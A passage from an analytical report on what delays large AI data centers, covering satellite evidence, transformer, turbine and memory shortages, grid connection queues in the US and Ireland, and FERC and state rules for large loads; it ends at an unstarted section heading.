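The Stargate site in Abilene is the best documented of the fast projects. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* concluded from an image taken on 26 September 2025 that the first two buildings were probably fully operational. They would need about 294 MW in total, at 147 MW each, while cooling for the first 25 MW was still being installed at the New Jersey site. Images of Abilene also show gas turbines and substations, so the developers did not have to rely only on the grid. Because Epoch AI's record tracks construction rather than developers' promises, Abilene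 is good evidence of how fast a very large site can be built but weak evidence that developers meet their dates.

### Why images cannot explain a delay

An image of finished chillers doesn't prove that a building has power. Knuhtsen and colleagues infer the October date of the first New Jersey delivery from the cooling equipment, which could just as well be idle. A substation looks the same from above whether or not the utility has closed the last breaker. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones, which can show that a building is giving off heat but not how many of its chips are running.

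It is even harder to determine why construction has stopped. Satellite images showed that work on the second phase of Fairwater paused in January 2025, but not whether Microsoft was short of power, had changed the design or wanted less capacity.

Permit files and regulators' letters can fill this gap, as they do for Project Jupiter, a campus that Oracle and the developer STACK Infrastructure plan in southern New Mexico. Knuhtsen and colleagues traced its history through public filings. The developers planned to power the site with two onsite gas plants and applied for each as a minor source of pollution, which meant each had to emit less than 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. State officials replied that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In March 2026 the officials postponed their decision from April to July and ordered a public hearing.

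Oracle withdrew the turbine applications in April and proposed fuel cells, which emit far less. The fuel cells still needed a new gas pipeline, but the state's land office had refused to let it cross state land, and federal regulators had objected that the pipeline lacked a sign-off on historic sites. In May the regulators opened a full review of the route. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, while SemiAnalysis expects the first power in 2029.

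## What order books and delivery times show about equipment

Evidence about equipment shortages comes mostly from the companies that make and buy the equipment, because satellite images rarely show what a stalled site is waiting for. Manufacturers tell investors how much they have sold but not yet delivered, research firms survey buyers about waiting times, and customs agencies record imports.

A manufacturer's backlog can exaggerate demand, just as a connection queue can. Suppose a factory makes 100 transformers a year and has 250 on order. A new buyer would expect to wait two and a half years. But if 50 of those orders are duplicates that buyers will cancel when another factory delivers first, the real wait is two years. A backlog measured in dollars also grows when prices rise, even if the number of machines on order stays the same.

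Survey results depend on who answers. A utility whose long-term contract reserves factory time may get a transformer much sooner than a new customer who asks for a quote, so average quoted times overstate the wait for large regular customers. Import records show actual deliveries, but the equipment was ordered years earlier.

### Large power transformers

The main suppliers include Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy and GE Vernova, which General Electric spun off in 2024. GE Vernova agreed in October 2025 to pay about $5.3 billion for the half of the transformer maker Prolec GE that it did not already own, according to Particle News' *GE Vernova beats on revenue reaffirms outlook as orders jump*. American buyers import about 80% of their large power transformers, mainly from Mexico and South Korea, according to *美国电网设备短缺加剧 变压器交货周期创历史新高* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 中财网.

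Transformer factories can't raise output quickly because much of the work is slow and specialized. Workers wind the copper coils largely by hand, often to a design made for a single customer. They dry the finished windings in ovens, because moisture would ruin the insulation, and then test the whole transformer at well above its operating voltage. A factory that hires more winders but has only one test hall may not ship many more transformers. Spencer and Singh, in the IEA's April report, also describe a severe worldwide shortage of skilled labor for this kind of manufacturing.

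A transformer's core needs grain-oriented electrical steel, whose crystals line up so that it magnetizes easily in one direction and wastes less energy as heat. Cleveland-Cliffs is the only American producer. 中财网 reports that the price of this steel has nearly doubled since 2020 and that the price of copper has risen more than 50%. The Biden administration awarded Cleveland-Cliffs $500 million to upgrade an electrical steel plant, but the current administration has reportedly reopened key terms of the grant.

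The most widely quoted waiting times come from a Wood Mackenzie survey from the second quarter of 2025. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reported that power transformers took an average of 128 weeks, or about two and a half years, from order to delivery. Generator step-up transformers, which connect power plants to the grid, took 144 weeks. Both averages are well below the four years in the article's title. Articles that quoted the survey as the current wait in the summer of 2026 were using figures about a year old.

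Other reports give different waits mainly because they describe different machines or worse cases. Dunlop (2026), in *Transformer shortages are straining America’s power grid*, cites analysts at the consulting firm PwC who report waits of up to four years for high-capacity transformers. Seattle DJC's *Short supplies of crucial equipment stymie changes to US electricity grid* (2026) says delivery can take more than three years. Kowalski (2026), in *Transformer Supply Crunch Isn't Solved by 2029*, gives a wait of 18 months or longer. These figures are all compatible with a typical wait of two to three years, which the IEA's Base Case already allows for.

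How long buyers waited before the shortage is less certain. Tuddenham (2026), in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*, reports that lead times have quadrupled in four years from about six months. The Chinese article gives a normal wait of only 12 to 16 weeks before the pandemic. That seems too short for a large transformer, which has to be custom designed, wound, dried and tested, so the figure probably describes smaller ones.

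Power transformer prices have risen 77% since 2019. American consumer prices rose by roughly a quarter over the same period, so the real increase was about 40%. Demand for substation transformers more than doubled between 2019 and 2025, and demand for generator step-up transformers rose 274%, according to Wood Mackenzie figures that Dunlop cites. Yet prices for step-up transformers rose only 45%, much less than for other kinds. Long-term contracts may have held them down, or the shortage may have led to longer waits instead of higher prices.

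Yury Dvorkin and Boyu Yao of Johns Hopkins University modeled the shortage in a November 2026 study, which Tuddenham describes. If electricity demand stays high, they found, the United States would fall almost 15% short of the transformers it needs over the next four years. Data centers could account for up to two thirds of the overall equipment shortfall. If demand grows only modestly, there would be enough transformers. The result therefore depends heavily on how many data centers open, which makes it hard to use for predicting that number.

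In the model, the shortage comes from raw materials. Copper runs short first, perhaps in 2027, and steel and nickel become almost impossible to find by 2030. This part of the study is less convincing, because transformer makers whose customers accept an 80% price rise can outbid most of the other industries that need copper and nickel. Factory space, electrical steel and trained workers are harder to get at short notice.

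Manufacturers are expanding, but slowly. Hitachi Energy plans a $528 million transformer factory in Gallman, Mississippi, as part of a $1.5 billion American program. Kowalski reports that construction starts in late 2026 and production in 2029. The factory will make transformers of 10 to 160 megavolt-amperes (roughly, megawatts) at up to 230,000 volts. The imagined 500 MW site needs 250 MW units and connects at 345,000 volts, so this factory could not supply it, but it could free other factories to do so. Prolec is spending about $300 million on its plants in the United States and Mexico, mainly to support sales in 2028, according to Statementdog's *GE Vernova Inc (GEV) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a summary of an investor call.

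A data center that needs to open in 2028 will therefore have to get most of its transformers from existing factories. Buyers could make better use of those factories by accepting standard designs, which would make transformers interchangeable. The Johns Hopkins researchers recommend standard designs, recycling materials from retired units, and fitting cheap sensors that show how much load installed transformers can safely carry.

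### When a three-year wait delays a site

The hypothetical 500 MW site shows how much the effect of a transformer shortage depends on the rest of the schedule. The data center building is ready in month 42, and final tests take three months. Ordering and installing the transformers takes 36 months. The cases below vary the month when the grid connection is ready except for the transformers, and the month when the developer orders them.

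| Case | Rest of grid connection ready | Transformer order | Transformers ready | Site opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New power line | Month 60 | Month 12 | Month 48 | Month 63 |
| Existing line with room | Month 36 | Month 12 | Month 48 | Month 51 |
| Existing line, early order | Month 36 | Month 6 | Month 42 | Month 45 |

In the first case, the original timetable, the three-year wait for transformers causes no delay because the power line takes longer. In the second, the building is ready six months before the transformers, so it opens six months late. In the third, the developer avoids this delay by ordering six months earlier, before it has zoning permission or the results of the utility's studies.

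Sites with good grid connections are the most exposed to a transformer shortage. Developers look for these sites in order to open quickly, so a long wait for transformers may do the most harm to the projects that would otherwise be fastest.

### Switchgear and breakers

A breaker on a high-voltage line has to stop tens of thousands of amperes during a fault. When its contacts separate, the current continues through the gap as an electric arc, which the breaker has to put out in a sealed chamber before it destroys the equipment. Factories need special laboratories to test this. The medium-voltage switchgear inside a data center is simpler and comes in more standard cabinets, so manufacturers can usually expand production of it faster.

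Many companies that make large transformers also make high-voltage switchgear. GE Vernova's electrification business sells both, and its orders roughly doubled in the third quarter of 2025 from a year earlier. By then, hyperscalers had ordered about $900 million of electrical equipment from the company in 2025, Particle News reports.

Demand kept rising in 2026. Hubbell, an American supplier of electrical equipment, said data centers' purchases had risen 80% since 2025 (Penrod, 2026, *Data center purchases of electrical equipment up 80% since 2025*). It also said a shortage of components for electricity meters would be over by the end of the year. Some equipment shortages clear within months, particularly for small parts that a factory can make in large numbers.

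Sales figures like these are weaker evidence of scarcity than delivery times, because an 80% rise in purchases could mean that suppliers are keeping up or that buyers are ordering far ahead. In the Johns Hopkins model, the gap for other grid equipment is larger than the gap for transformers, at 30% if demand stays high and 16% if it grows modestly. But that category also includes the converters that connect batteries and solar farms, so the figures don't establish how scarce breakers are.

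A shortage of one part can also delay several kinds of equipment. Transformers and some breakers, for example, both need bushings, which are insulated conductors that carry current through a transformer's steel tank or a breaker's housing. GE Vernova (2026) announced in October that it would buy Trench Group, which makes bushings and other high-voltage equipment. Buying a supplier secures its parts for one manufacturer but does not by itself increase how many are made.

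### Gas turbines

GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the world's large gas turbines. The first rows of blades work in gas hotter than their metal's melting point, so specialist foundries cast them from nickel alloys with narrow cooling channels inside. Some of these foundries also supply jet engine makers, and a new casting line has to pass long tests before a turbine maker will rely on it.

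Manufacturers also remember that turbine orders peaked around 2000 and then collapsed, leaving factories underused. Spencer and Singh find that most large manufacturers are now raising output within existing factories rather than building new ones. Siemens Energy plans to raise output from 17 GW a year in 2024 to 30 GW a year between 2028 and 2030. GE Vernova aimed for 20 GW a year by mid-2026 and 24 GW by 2028, and Mitsubishi plans a 30% increase. Together, the leading producers could make about 50 to 60 GW a year in early 2026.

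GE Vernova publishes the most detailed order figures. They combine firm orders with slot reservations, in which a customer pays to hold a place on the production schedule.

| End of quarter | Orders and reservations |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | 55 GW |
| September 2025 | 62 GW |
| December 2025 | 83 GW |
| March 2026 | 100 GW |
| June 2026 | 116 GW |
| September 2026 | 122 GW |

The total has more than doubled in 15 months, and GE Vernova expects it to reach at least 130 GW by the end of 2026. But only 29 GW of the 62 GW in September 2025 were firm orders, and the other 33 GW were reservations, according to Utility Dive's *GE Vernova bullish on electrical infrastructure as turbine backlog grows* (2025). Paying for a slot shows more commitment than asking for a quote, but customers can still change their minds before a reservation becomes an order, especially if they hold slots with two manufacturers.

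The backlog is at least consistent with the company's delivery dates. If GE Vernova makes 20 GW a year through 2027 and 24 GW a year afterward, it would need until the second half of 2031 to work through the 116 GW it had on order in June 2026. In July, chief executive Scott Strazik said the company was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Nine months earlier, it had sold most of its slots only through 2028. The wait for a new customer therefore grew from a little over three years to about five.

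Prices have risen too. According to Statementdog, GE Vernova's managers told investors in October 2025 that reservations carried higher prices and profit margins than existing orders and that they saw no sign of prices falling. A manufacturer has an obvious reason to tell investors this, but buyers kept signing, and the backlog grew by another 60 GW over the next year.

### What the 70% rise in turbine orders counts

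The IEA reported that gas turbine orders rose 70% in 2025. This figure covers orders worldwide for all uses, and data centers directly accounted for only a small part of them. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* mistakenly described it as a rise in orders for turbines "to power data centres".

Spencer and Singh report that buyers in the United States ordered about 54 GW in 2025, and that buyers elsewhere made up nearly 60% of the world market. That puts the world total at around 130 GW. If that was 70% more than in 2024, orders rose by a little over 50 GW, from about 77 GW.

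The IEA could link only about 10% of the American turbine orders, or 5.4 GW, directly to data centers, which is about 4% of world orders. Even if all of these orders came on top of the 2024 total, they would account for only about a tenth of the increase. Orders outside the United States rose by a third, and data centers have hardly driven electricity demand in most of those countries. Kauf attributes the surge to general growth in electricity use combined with data center demand in some regions.

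Data centers also affect orders indirectly, because utilities buy turbines to serve them. Another 24 GW of the American orders came from states where data centers use a lot of electricity or are growing fast. If all of those turbines were for data centers, data centers would account for about 29 GW in total, or 23% of world orders. Those states also have new factories and growing populations, so the true share is probably between 4% and 23%.

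The IEA's figure for direct orders may miss some early commitments, since a count of firm orders would leave out paid reservations. In late 2025, Strazik said that hyperscalers held about a third of GE Vernova's paid reservations, according to Particle News. If he meant a third of the capacity, that would be around 11 GW at one manufacturer, twice the direct orders that the IEA found in the whole United States.

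### Chips, memory and packaging

Nvidia designs the most widely used AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. TSMC and a few other companies then join the processor and its memory into one unit, a step called advanced packaging. A shortage of packaging capacity held back chip production in 2025, and Spencer and Singh report that memory had become the tighter limit by early 2026.

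Memory became scarce because each AI system needs much more of it. The leading systems had less than 150 gigabytes in 2023 and will have more than 1,000 by 2027. The high-bandwidth memory that AI systems use also takes up about three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so ordinary memory becomes scarcer too when manufacturers switch production lines to AI memory.

Memory prices rose roughly tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026. Inventories fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks' during 2025. These are better signs of a real shortage than a long order book, because duplicate orders lengthen the order book without reducing inventories.

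Memory manufacturers have also been through gluts. In 2023, they lost billions of dollars and cut production after demand for phones and computers fell. They have since started building new factories, which take about two years to open, while the wait for a turbine is five years. The memory shortage will therefore probably ease sooner, unless demand for AI chips grows faster than memory production.

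### Power electronics and dependence on China

Denser servers also create demand for power-conversion equipment that can handle much more power without taking up much more space, and respond within a fraction of a second when the load swings. The elevenfold rise in server power density that the IEA reports from 2020 to 2025 corresponds roughly to Nvidia's move from racks of about 13 kilowatts to racks of 130. The IEA expects a further fourfold rise by 2027, which would come with announced racks of around 600 kilowatts.

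Power electronics do this with semiconductors that switch current on and off thousands of times a second or more. Designers want to replace ordinary silicon with silicon carbide and gallium nitride, which can handle higher voltages and produce less heat when switching. Moving from 400 to 800 volts also lets cables carry the same power with a quarter of the copper. In some designs, a solid-state transformer that uses this kind of switching would replace the usual heavy transformer and need 70% less material. Spencer and Singh caution that large solid-state transformers are not yet on the market, so they won't relieve the transformer shortage in the next few years.

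These parts depend on China far more than turbines or large transformers do. China supplies 99% of the world's refined gallium and about half of its silicon carbide power electronics. It also has around 60% of the market for ferrite cores, which solid-state transformers need, and 99% of the manufacturing capacity for lithium iron phosphate batteries, the most common kind for large-scale storage. According to the IEA, governments have already restricted trade in batteries and in the minerals for advanced power electronics.

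A cutoff could be serious, but the best available estimate is for the American grid as a whole. Tuddenham reports that when Dvorkin and Yao modeled a cut of up to 70% in materials from unstable trading partners, the transformer shortfall grew from almost 15% to about 25%, and the gap for other equipment from 30% to 36%. The modeled disruption is severe, closer to an embargo than to a tariff.

A tariff raises the price of a transformer without stopping delivery, and AI developers can easily afford it. Spencer and Singh put the cost of an advanced AI data center at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, including its chips, so the hypothetical 500 MW site would cost $20 billion to $25 billion. If its three transformers cost $10 million each, which is a guess, a 25% tariff would add $7.5 million, or less than 0.04% of the total. A small utility replacing an old transformer, however, might have to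 raise its rates.

Tariffs could encourage manufacturers to build more factories in the United States. Until those open, American buyers, who import 80% of their large transformers, have few domestic suppliers. Tariffs on steel and copper would also raise costs for the American factories meant to replace those imports.

### Ordering early and who goes without

Large technology companies can avoid some of these waits by reserving equipment before they need it, or by buying power from a company that did. Chevron ordered seven large turbines from GE Vernova about two years before it signed a 20-year agreement to supply Microsoft with electricity, according to Global Data Center Hub. Chevron took the risk of ordering without a customer, and Microsoft benefited from the early place in the queue.

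Paying extra for speed also makes sense for developers. Doubling the price of the imagined site's transformers would add $30 million to a project of at least $20 billion. The developer would probably think that worth the money if it brought the opening forward by even a month.

Dvorkin objects that someone else then has to wait. He told Trapnell (2026), in *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*, that utilities have to outbid data center developers and that the extra cost ends up on customers' electricity bills. He also expects manufacturers to deliver first to whoever pays the most, which would leave small utilities until last. His prediction is reasonable and he is an expert, but he gives no count of how often utilities have lost out so far.

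His argument is strongest for the next two or three years. If factories can make only 100 transformers a year, 20 extra for data centers mean 20 fewer for everyone else. Over a longer period, reservations can increase supply, because a manufacturer with paid orders through 2031 has less reason to fear another glut. GE Vernova and Siemens Energy are expanding partly for this reason. A national shortfall of 15% would probably reduce transformer deliveries to AI sites by less than 15%, because other buyers would absorb more of the loss.

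But a data center can't escape the shortage entirely by taking equipment from utilities. It may own the transformers at its substation, but it also depends on upgrades elsewhere on the grid, and the utility has to buy the transformers for those. In the first case in the table above, if the utility lost its place in the queue and finished its work in month 72 instead of month 60, the site would open a year later, even though its own transformers had been ready since month 48.

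## What grid records show about substations, transmission and queues

A new power line often takes longer to complete than the data center it serves, even when the utility has all the transformers it needs. According to the IEA's *Electricity 2026*, building a data center takes 1 to 3 years, while planning, permitting and completing new grid infrastructure takes 5 to 15 years.

### Why a line takes longer than a building

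A data center stands on one plot that its developer controls, while a 50-mile power line might cross 200 properties. Before building the line, the utility usually has to convince a state commission that the line is necessary, compare several routes, study their effects on wetlands and historic sites, and attend public hearings. Moving the route away from one landowner brings it closer to another, so opposition can delay the line by years.

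The utility also needs easements, which are permanent rights to run a line over someone else's land. Most owners settle, but the line can't operate until it is complete, so the last few owners can determine when it opens. In most American states, the utility can ask a court to grant the rights at a fair price, but this takes more time. If the line serves several utilities' customers, regulators also have to decide how to split the cost.

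Late in the project, crews must switch off existing lines or substations to connect the new one. The grid operator allows this only when the rest of the grid can carry the load, usually in the mild weeks of spring and autumn. If a breaker arrives two weeks late and the crew misses its October slot, the crew may have to wait until March. A substation next to an existing line avoids most of the routing and land work, but it still needs studies, equipment and a scheduled outage.

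Utilities can avoid some of this by getting more out of the lines they have. The IEA compares the options:

| Upgrade | How it works | Added capacity | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic line rating | Operators send more power when cool or windy weather keeps the wires from overheating | 20–30% | 1–2 years |
| Advanced power flow control | Devices shift power from full lines to emptier ones | 10–20% | 2–3 years |
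| Reconductoring | Crews hang better wires, often on the existing towers | 50–100% | 3–4 years |
| Voltage uprating | The utility runs an existing route at a higher voltage | 100–200% | 4–7 years |
| New high-voltage line | The utility builds a new route | Depends on the line | 7 years or more |

The quickest upgrade helps data centers least because it relies on a line's spare capacity, which is lowest on hot, still afternoons, when demand for power is often highest. Reconductoring adds capacity in all weather, but the IEA thinks it could cover only 1% to 5% of the world's grid.

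The imagined 500 MW site assumed 48 months for its substation and line, which is optimistic judging by this table. The site would open in month 63 on that assumption, in month 99 if the line took seven years after the studies, and in month 51 if the utility could reconductor an existing line in three years.

### Where a request loses time

An incomplete application can delay a connection request from the start. The delay is longer if the developer later changes the project's size, because engineers have to repeat their work.

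The application next waits for a study, often behind power plants as well as other data centers. PJM, the largest American grid operator, runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, and in Washington, D.C. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) describes how PJM studies requests from generators and requests for long-term transmission service in a single queue, in up to three phases. PJM still has separate rules for requests from April 2018 through September 2021 whose applicants had no connection agreement by July 2023. Some of those applicants could therefore have waited five years for an agreement.

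A data center doesn't necessarily join that queue. If its local utility already has transmission service from PJM, the utility can notify PJM of the new load and amend its existing agreement. PJM's queue is therefore a poor guide to how long data centers in its region wait, and individual utilities hold much of the relevant record.

Large AI sites also need more study than ordinary customers. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in the central United States, can require up to three extra studies. Since January 2026, its rules have limited how fast a large user's demand may change, normally to 20 MW a minute. At that rate, a 250 MW swing that would take one second at the imagined site would have to be spread over 12.5 minutes. The site would need batteries to smooth the swing, and engineers would have to model those too.

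A data center can be delayed when other developers withdraw their projects. Suppose four developers each want 500 MW in the same area, and a study finds that together they need a $400 million line, or $100 million each. If one drops out, engineers have to check whether the remaining 1,500 MW still requires the line. If it does, each share rises to $133 million, which might persuade a second developer to leave. The last two would then have to pay $200 million each, or they might not need the line at all, and the utility would have wasted its design work. If each restudy takes six months, the two withdrawals delay the remaining developers by a year.

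Grid operators ask for larger deposits so that weak projects leave the queue before the study rather than after it. Some have replaced "first come, first served" with "first ready, first connected", which moves a project with land and financing ahead of an older request without them. These changes can shorten the wait for a study, but the utility still has to build whatever the study shows is needed.

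### What the 2,500 GW in the world's queues contains

The IEA counts more than 2,500 GW of projects in connection queues worldwide. Most of this is renewable power, and the rest is storage and large electricity users. AEA, an Albanian energy association, cites an IEA figure of at least 1,700 GW for renewable projects at an advanced stage, which leaves about 800 GW for storage and large users.

American utilities alone had about 500 GW of requests from large users in December 2025, so the IEA probably left many early requests out of its 2,500 GW total. That makes the total not comparable with the raw queues in Texas or Virginia. It also isn't a measure of unmet demand, because most of the projects would supply electricity. A delayed solar farm can still hurt a data center if the utility was relying on its output or if both projects need the same engineers.

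The IEA estimates that annual grid investment must rise by about 50% by 2030, from $400 billion to around $600 billion. Prices of key grid components have nearly doubled in five years, so the grid may not grow in proportion to spending. If prices rose another 20%, a 50% increase in spending would buy only 25% more equipment and labor.

Better use of existing grids could help sooner. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* (2026) estimates that up to 1,600 GW of queued projects could connect this way, more than half of it through non-firm connections for both generators and users. That is what existing grids could physically accommodate. Connecting that much would also require regulators to change the rules and customers to accept the terms. Non-firm terms are harder for a data center to accept than for a solar farm. When the operator curtails them, a solar farm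 loses some sales, while a data center has to stop computing or run its own generators and batteries.

### The fifth of capacity at risk

The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that grid constraints could delay around 20% of the data center capacity planned by 2030. The agency examined where companies planned to build, along with grid congestion, connection policies and waiting times. It then created several scenarios for how many projects would connect late.

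This method usefully distinguishes sites on crowded grids from sites with spare power. But it forecasts delays instead of counting them, and it gives no typical length for them. It is also unclear which total the one-fifth at risk is a share of. The IEA refers to planned capacity, but its chart compares the capacity at risk with the additions in its own Base Case, which are much smaller than developers' total plans.

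Grid delays would have a modest effect on data centers' total electricity use in 2030, even if the IEA had made no other allowance for them. At the growth rate in the November projection, that use would rise by about 240 TWh in the two years before 2030. If a fifth of new capacity opened two years late, the 2030 total would be about 48 TWh, or 5%, lower.

The share at risk has probably not fallen since 2025. The IEA (2026) reported in April that about 65% of the data center capacity under construction is in existing clusters, where data centers already use as much as 20% to 30% of the electricity. Another large site is most likely to need a new power line in these clusters.

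### Dublin

In November 2021 Ireland's energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, told grid operators to consider a data center's location and whether it could supply its own power or reduce its demand. EirGrid, which runs the Irish transmission grid, then indicated that it did not expect to connect new data centers around Dublin until 2028.

Data centers' electricity use kept growing, and their share of Ireland's metered electricity rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024, according to the country's Central Statistics Office. Companies that already had connection agreements continued to open halls and fill them with servers. A halt on new agreements therefore takes several years to reduce electricity use, and until then its effect can be almost invisible in national consumption figures.

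Rules issued by Ireland's regulator in December 2025 require a new data center to provide dispatchable generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match the grid capacity it requests. After a transition period, it must also cover 80% of its annual electricity use with additional renewable power generated in Ireland. The rules give developers a way to connect, but those relying on gas turbines would wait about five years for the turbines instead of waiting for the grid.

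Connection requests in the Canadian province of Alberta reached 16 GW, more than its peak demand, and the grid operator temporarily capped new data center connections at 1.2 GW. The cap is less than 8% of the capacity requested, but some of the remaining requests would never have become data centers.

### Northern Virginia and the PJM grid

Northern Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centers. In July 2022 the local utility, Dominion Energy, warned developers in eastern Loudoun County that it might not be able to meet their full demand until new transmission lines opened, perhaps in 2026. By August 2024 it was telling developers of the largest sites that a connection could take up to seven years.

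Dominion still connected about 15 data centers in 2024, with roughly 1 GW of capacity. Most of those projects had applied years earlier, so the long wait quoted in 2024 will affect openings mainly around 2030. Recent openings are therefore weak evidence that the grid is no longer a problem.

PJM has forecast that its peak demand will grow by 32 GW from 2024 to 2030, and that data centers will account for 30 GW of the growth. In January 2026 it lowered its forecast of the 2030 peak by only 0.875 GW. Some local forecasts are much less stable. ComEd, the utility for northern Illinois, expected large users to add 11 GW by 2040 in its latest submission to PJM, more than double the figure from a year earlier. AES Ohio expects 6.3 GW of new load by 2032, which would nearly triple its peak. A utility can't plan lines confidently when its forecast changes this much, since it could build too little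 or leave customers paying for unused lines.

Buckeye Power, an Ohio electricity supplier owned by local cooperatives, told FERC that about 10 GW of growth in Dominion's area had led to about $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM. Buckeye has an interest in emphasizing the cost, because its members share it. Even so, its figures work out to $1,200 per kilowatt, while an advanced AI data center costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt. AI companies could pay for the lines themselves and add at most about 3% to their budgets.

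### Texas

The Texas queue grew nearly sevenfold in 18 months:

| Date | Requests from large users |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | 63 GW |
| April 2025 | 130 GW |
| January 2026 | More than 230 GW |
| April 2026 | More than 410 GW |
| June 2026 | 438 GW |

The latest figure for Texas's interconnection queue is 438 GW, according to Walton (2026), *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*. Data center requests have pushed official forecasts so high that Texas would have to more than quadruple its energy production in six years to meet them. ERCOT, which produces the forecasts, says they are wrong because of the influx of these requests, according to ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (2026).

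In June 2025, Texas passed Senate Bill 6, which covers new electricity users of at least 75 MW. Applicants must pay for a study, show control of a site, and disclose whether they are seeking power for a similar project elsewhere in Texas that could replace the proposed one. This exposes some duplicate requests, but not those in other states. The law also requires equipment that lets the grid operator cut off new large users in an emergency.

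The queue more than tripled between April 2025 and June 2026, so passing the law did not stop its growth. But growth slowed from about 60 GW a month in early 2026 to about 14 GW a month between April and June. The law's requirements may explain the slowdown, but developers may also have rushed to file before the rules tightened.

In June 2026 Texas's utility commission approved a process in which ERCOT studies many requests together, starting with a group called Batch Zero. CenterPoint, the utility for the Houston area, expects about 14 GW of its projects to qualify (Walton, 2026, *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas’ ‘Batch Zero’ large-load interconnection*). It also expects its load to grow by 50% by the end of 2029. The 14 GW is only 3% of the statewide queue, but it equals about a sixth of Texas's peak demand.

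Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center request in the queue. *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (Patel, 2026) reports that projects could lose access to the grid if they don't disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the community.

### Federal rules for connecting large users

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates electricity transmission between American states. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright proposed that FERC standardize the procedures for connecting large users. On 18 June 2026 FERC issued six separate orders, one for each regional grid operator it regulates, rather than the national rule many people expected. Willkie's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026) calls this a significant departure from the commission's usual approach. *Federal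 Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reports that the orders fell short of what the Trump administration wanted.

FERC ordered PJM to justify its existing rules or explain how it would fix them. FERC proposed to define a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer that needs at least 50 MW at one site and connects at more than 69,000 volts. It also asked for clear application and study procedures, more openness about upgrade costs, services for customers willing to limit their demand, and rules for power plants that serve a nearby data center.

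Those plants matter because a data center and a generator can need less new transmission if they are close together. If a 500 MW plant sits one substation away from a 500 MW data center, most of the power travels only a short distance, but engineers who study the two separately may conclude that each needs a long line.

The orders gave the operators 60 days, but the operators did not file their main proposals until 16 November. PJM had asked to put the case on hold, with consultations planned through September, according to an August order (FERC, 2026). *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM now proposes to study large users and generators in a single one-year review.

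The timeline for the hypothetical 500 MW site already includes a one-year study. If FERC approved the plan in early 2027 and the first review began at once, a site that needed a line taking four years to build after the study would get power in 2032. Before 2030, the reform could speed up projects mainly where the grid needs little construction or the developer accepts non-firm service.

SPP already offers such a service, which FERC approved on 5 June 2026. It lets a large user draw power when the grid has room while the utility completes its upgrades. The customer can use it for at most seven years, a limit meant to ensure that customers pursue a permanent connection. PJM also plans both firm and non-firm service for large users, according to *Show Cause for Large Loads Framework* (Bielak, 2026).

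FERC's authority has limits. In October it rejected most of a PJM plan to curtail large users that lacked matching new generation, because the plan intruded on state powers and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). The June orders also don't apply to ERCOT, whose grid is mostly outside FERC's jurisdiction, or to utilities in the Southeast that don't belong to a regional operator.

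### Tariffs that make applicants commit

A large-load tariff sets a utility's special terms for very big customers, such as deposits, minimum payments and exit fees, which make it expensive to request power and not use it. AEP Ohio, which serves the fast-growing data center cluster around Columbus, has the clearest record from before and after such a tariff.

The utility stopped accepting new data center requests in central Ohio in March 2023 because it lacked transmission capacity. By the time state regulators approved its tariff in July 2025, developers had expressed interest in about 30 GW. Under the tariff, a new data center has to pay for at least 85% of the capacity it reserves, even if it uses less, for up to 12 years, including a ramp-up period. It also has to show that it can afford this, and it has to pay a fee if it leaves early. The imagined 500 MW site would pay for at least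 425 MW once it reached full size.

AEP Ohio then asked developers to confirm their plans, and requests fell 57%, to about 13 GW. The drop is strong evidence that many applicants weren't ready to commit. But some of the missing 17 GW may have moved to other states or to onsite power, so it may not all have been speculative. The remaining 13 GW isn't certain to be built, because developers can still fail to find tenants or money.

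States are adopting more of these tariffs, according to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*, and FERC asked for something similar for transmission costs in its June orders. The law firm White & Case says large customers would have to guarantee a minimum contribution. If other utilities' queues dropped like AEP Ohio's, the US total could shrink by hundreds of gigawatts in a year while construction continued at the same pace.

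### Measuring delay from queue records

The size of a queue is a poor guide to how long a project waits. At the end of 2024, Dominion had about 40 GW of data center capacity at various stages of contracting, and it had connected 1 GW that year. At that rate the queue would take 40 years to clear, but no developer faces a wait that long, because some projects will drop out, others want power only in the 2030s, and Dominion can connect more each year as it builds lines.

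Average waiting times for completed connections understate delays because they leave out the projects still waiting, which include the worst delays. Suppose ten data centers applied six years ago. Five got power after three years on average, and the other five are still waiting. The average wait for the completed projects is three years, but the average for all ten is already 4.5 years and rising. However, counting abandoned projects as still waiting exaggerates delays.

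Measuring how much the grid delays AI data centers requires four dates for each site: when the developer applied, when the utility promised power, when it delivered the power, and when the building was ready to use it. Utilities' records rarely include the last date, and without it no one can tell whether late power delivery delayed the opening.

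## What reliability assessments show about dependable generation

A data center with a finished power line can still run short of electricity if its region has too few power plants to supply everyone at once. Grid operators and reliability bodies therefore estimate, several years ahead, whether a region will have enough dependable generation, meaning power plants and storage that operators can count on when need is greatest.

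### Why yearly energy is not enough

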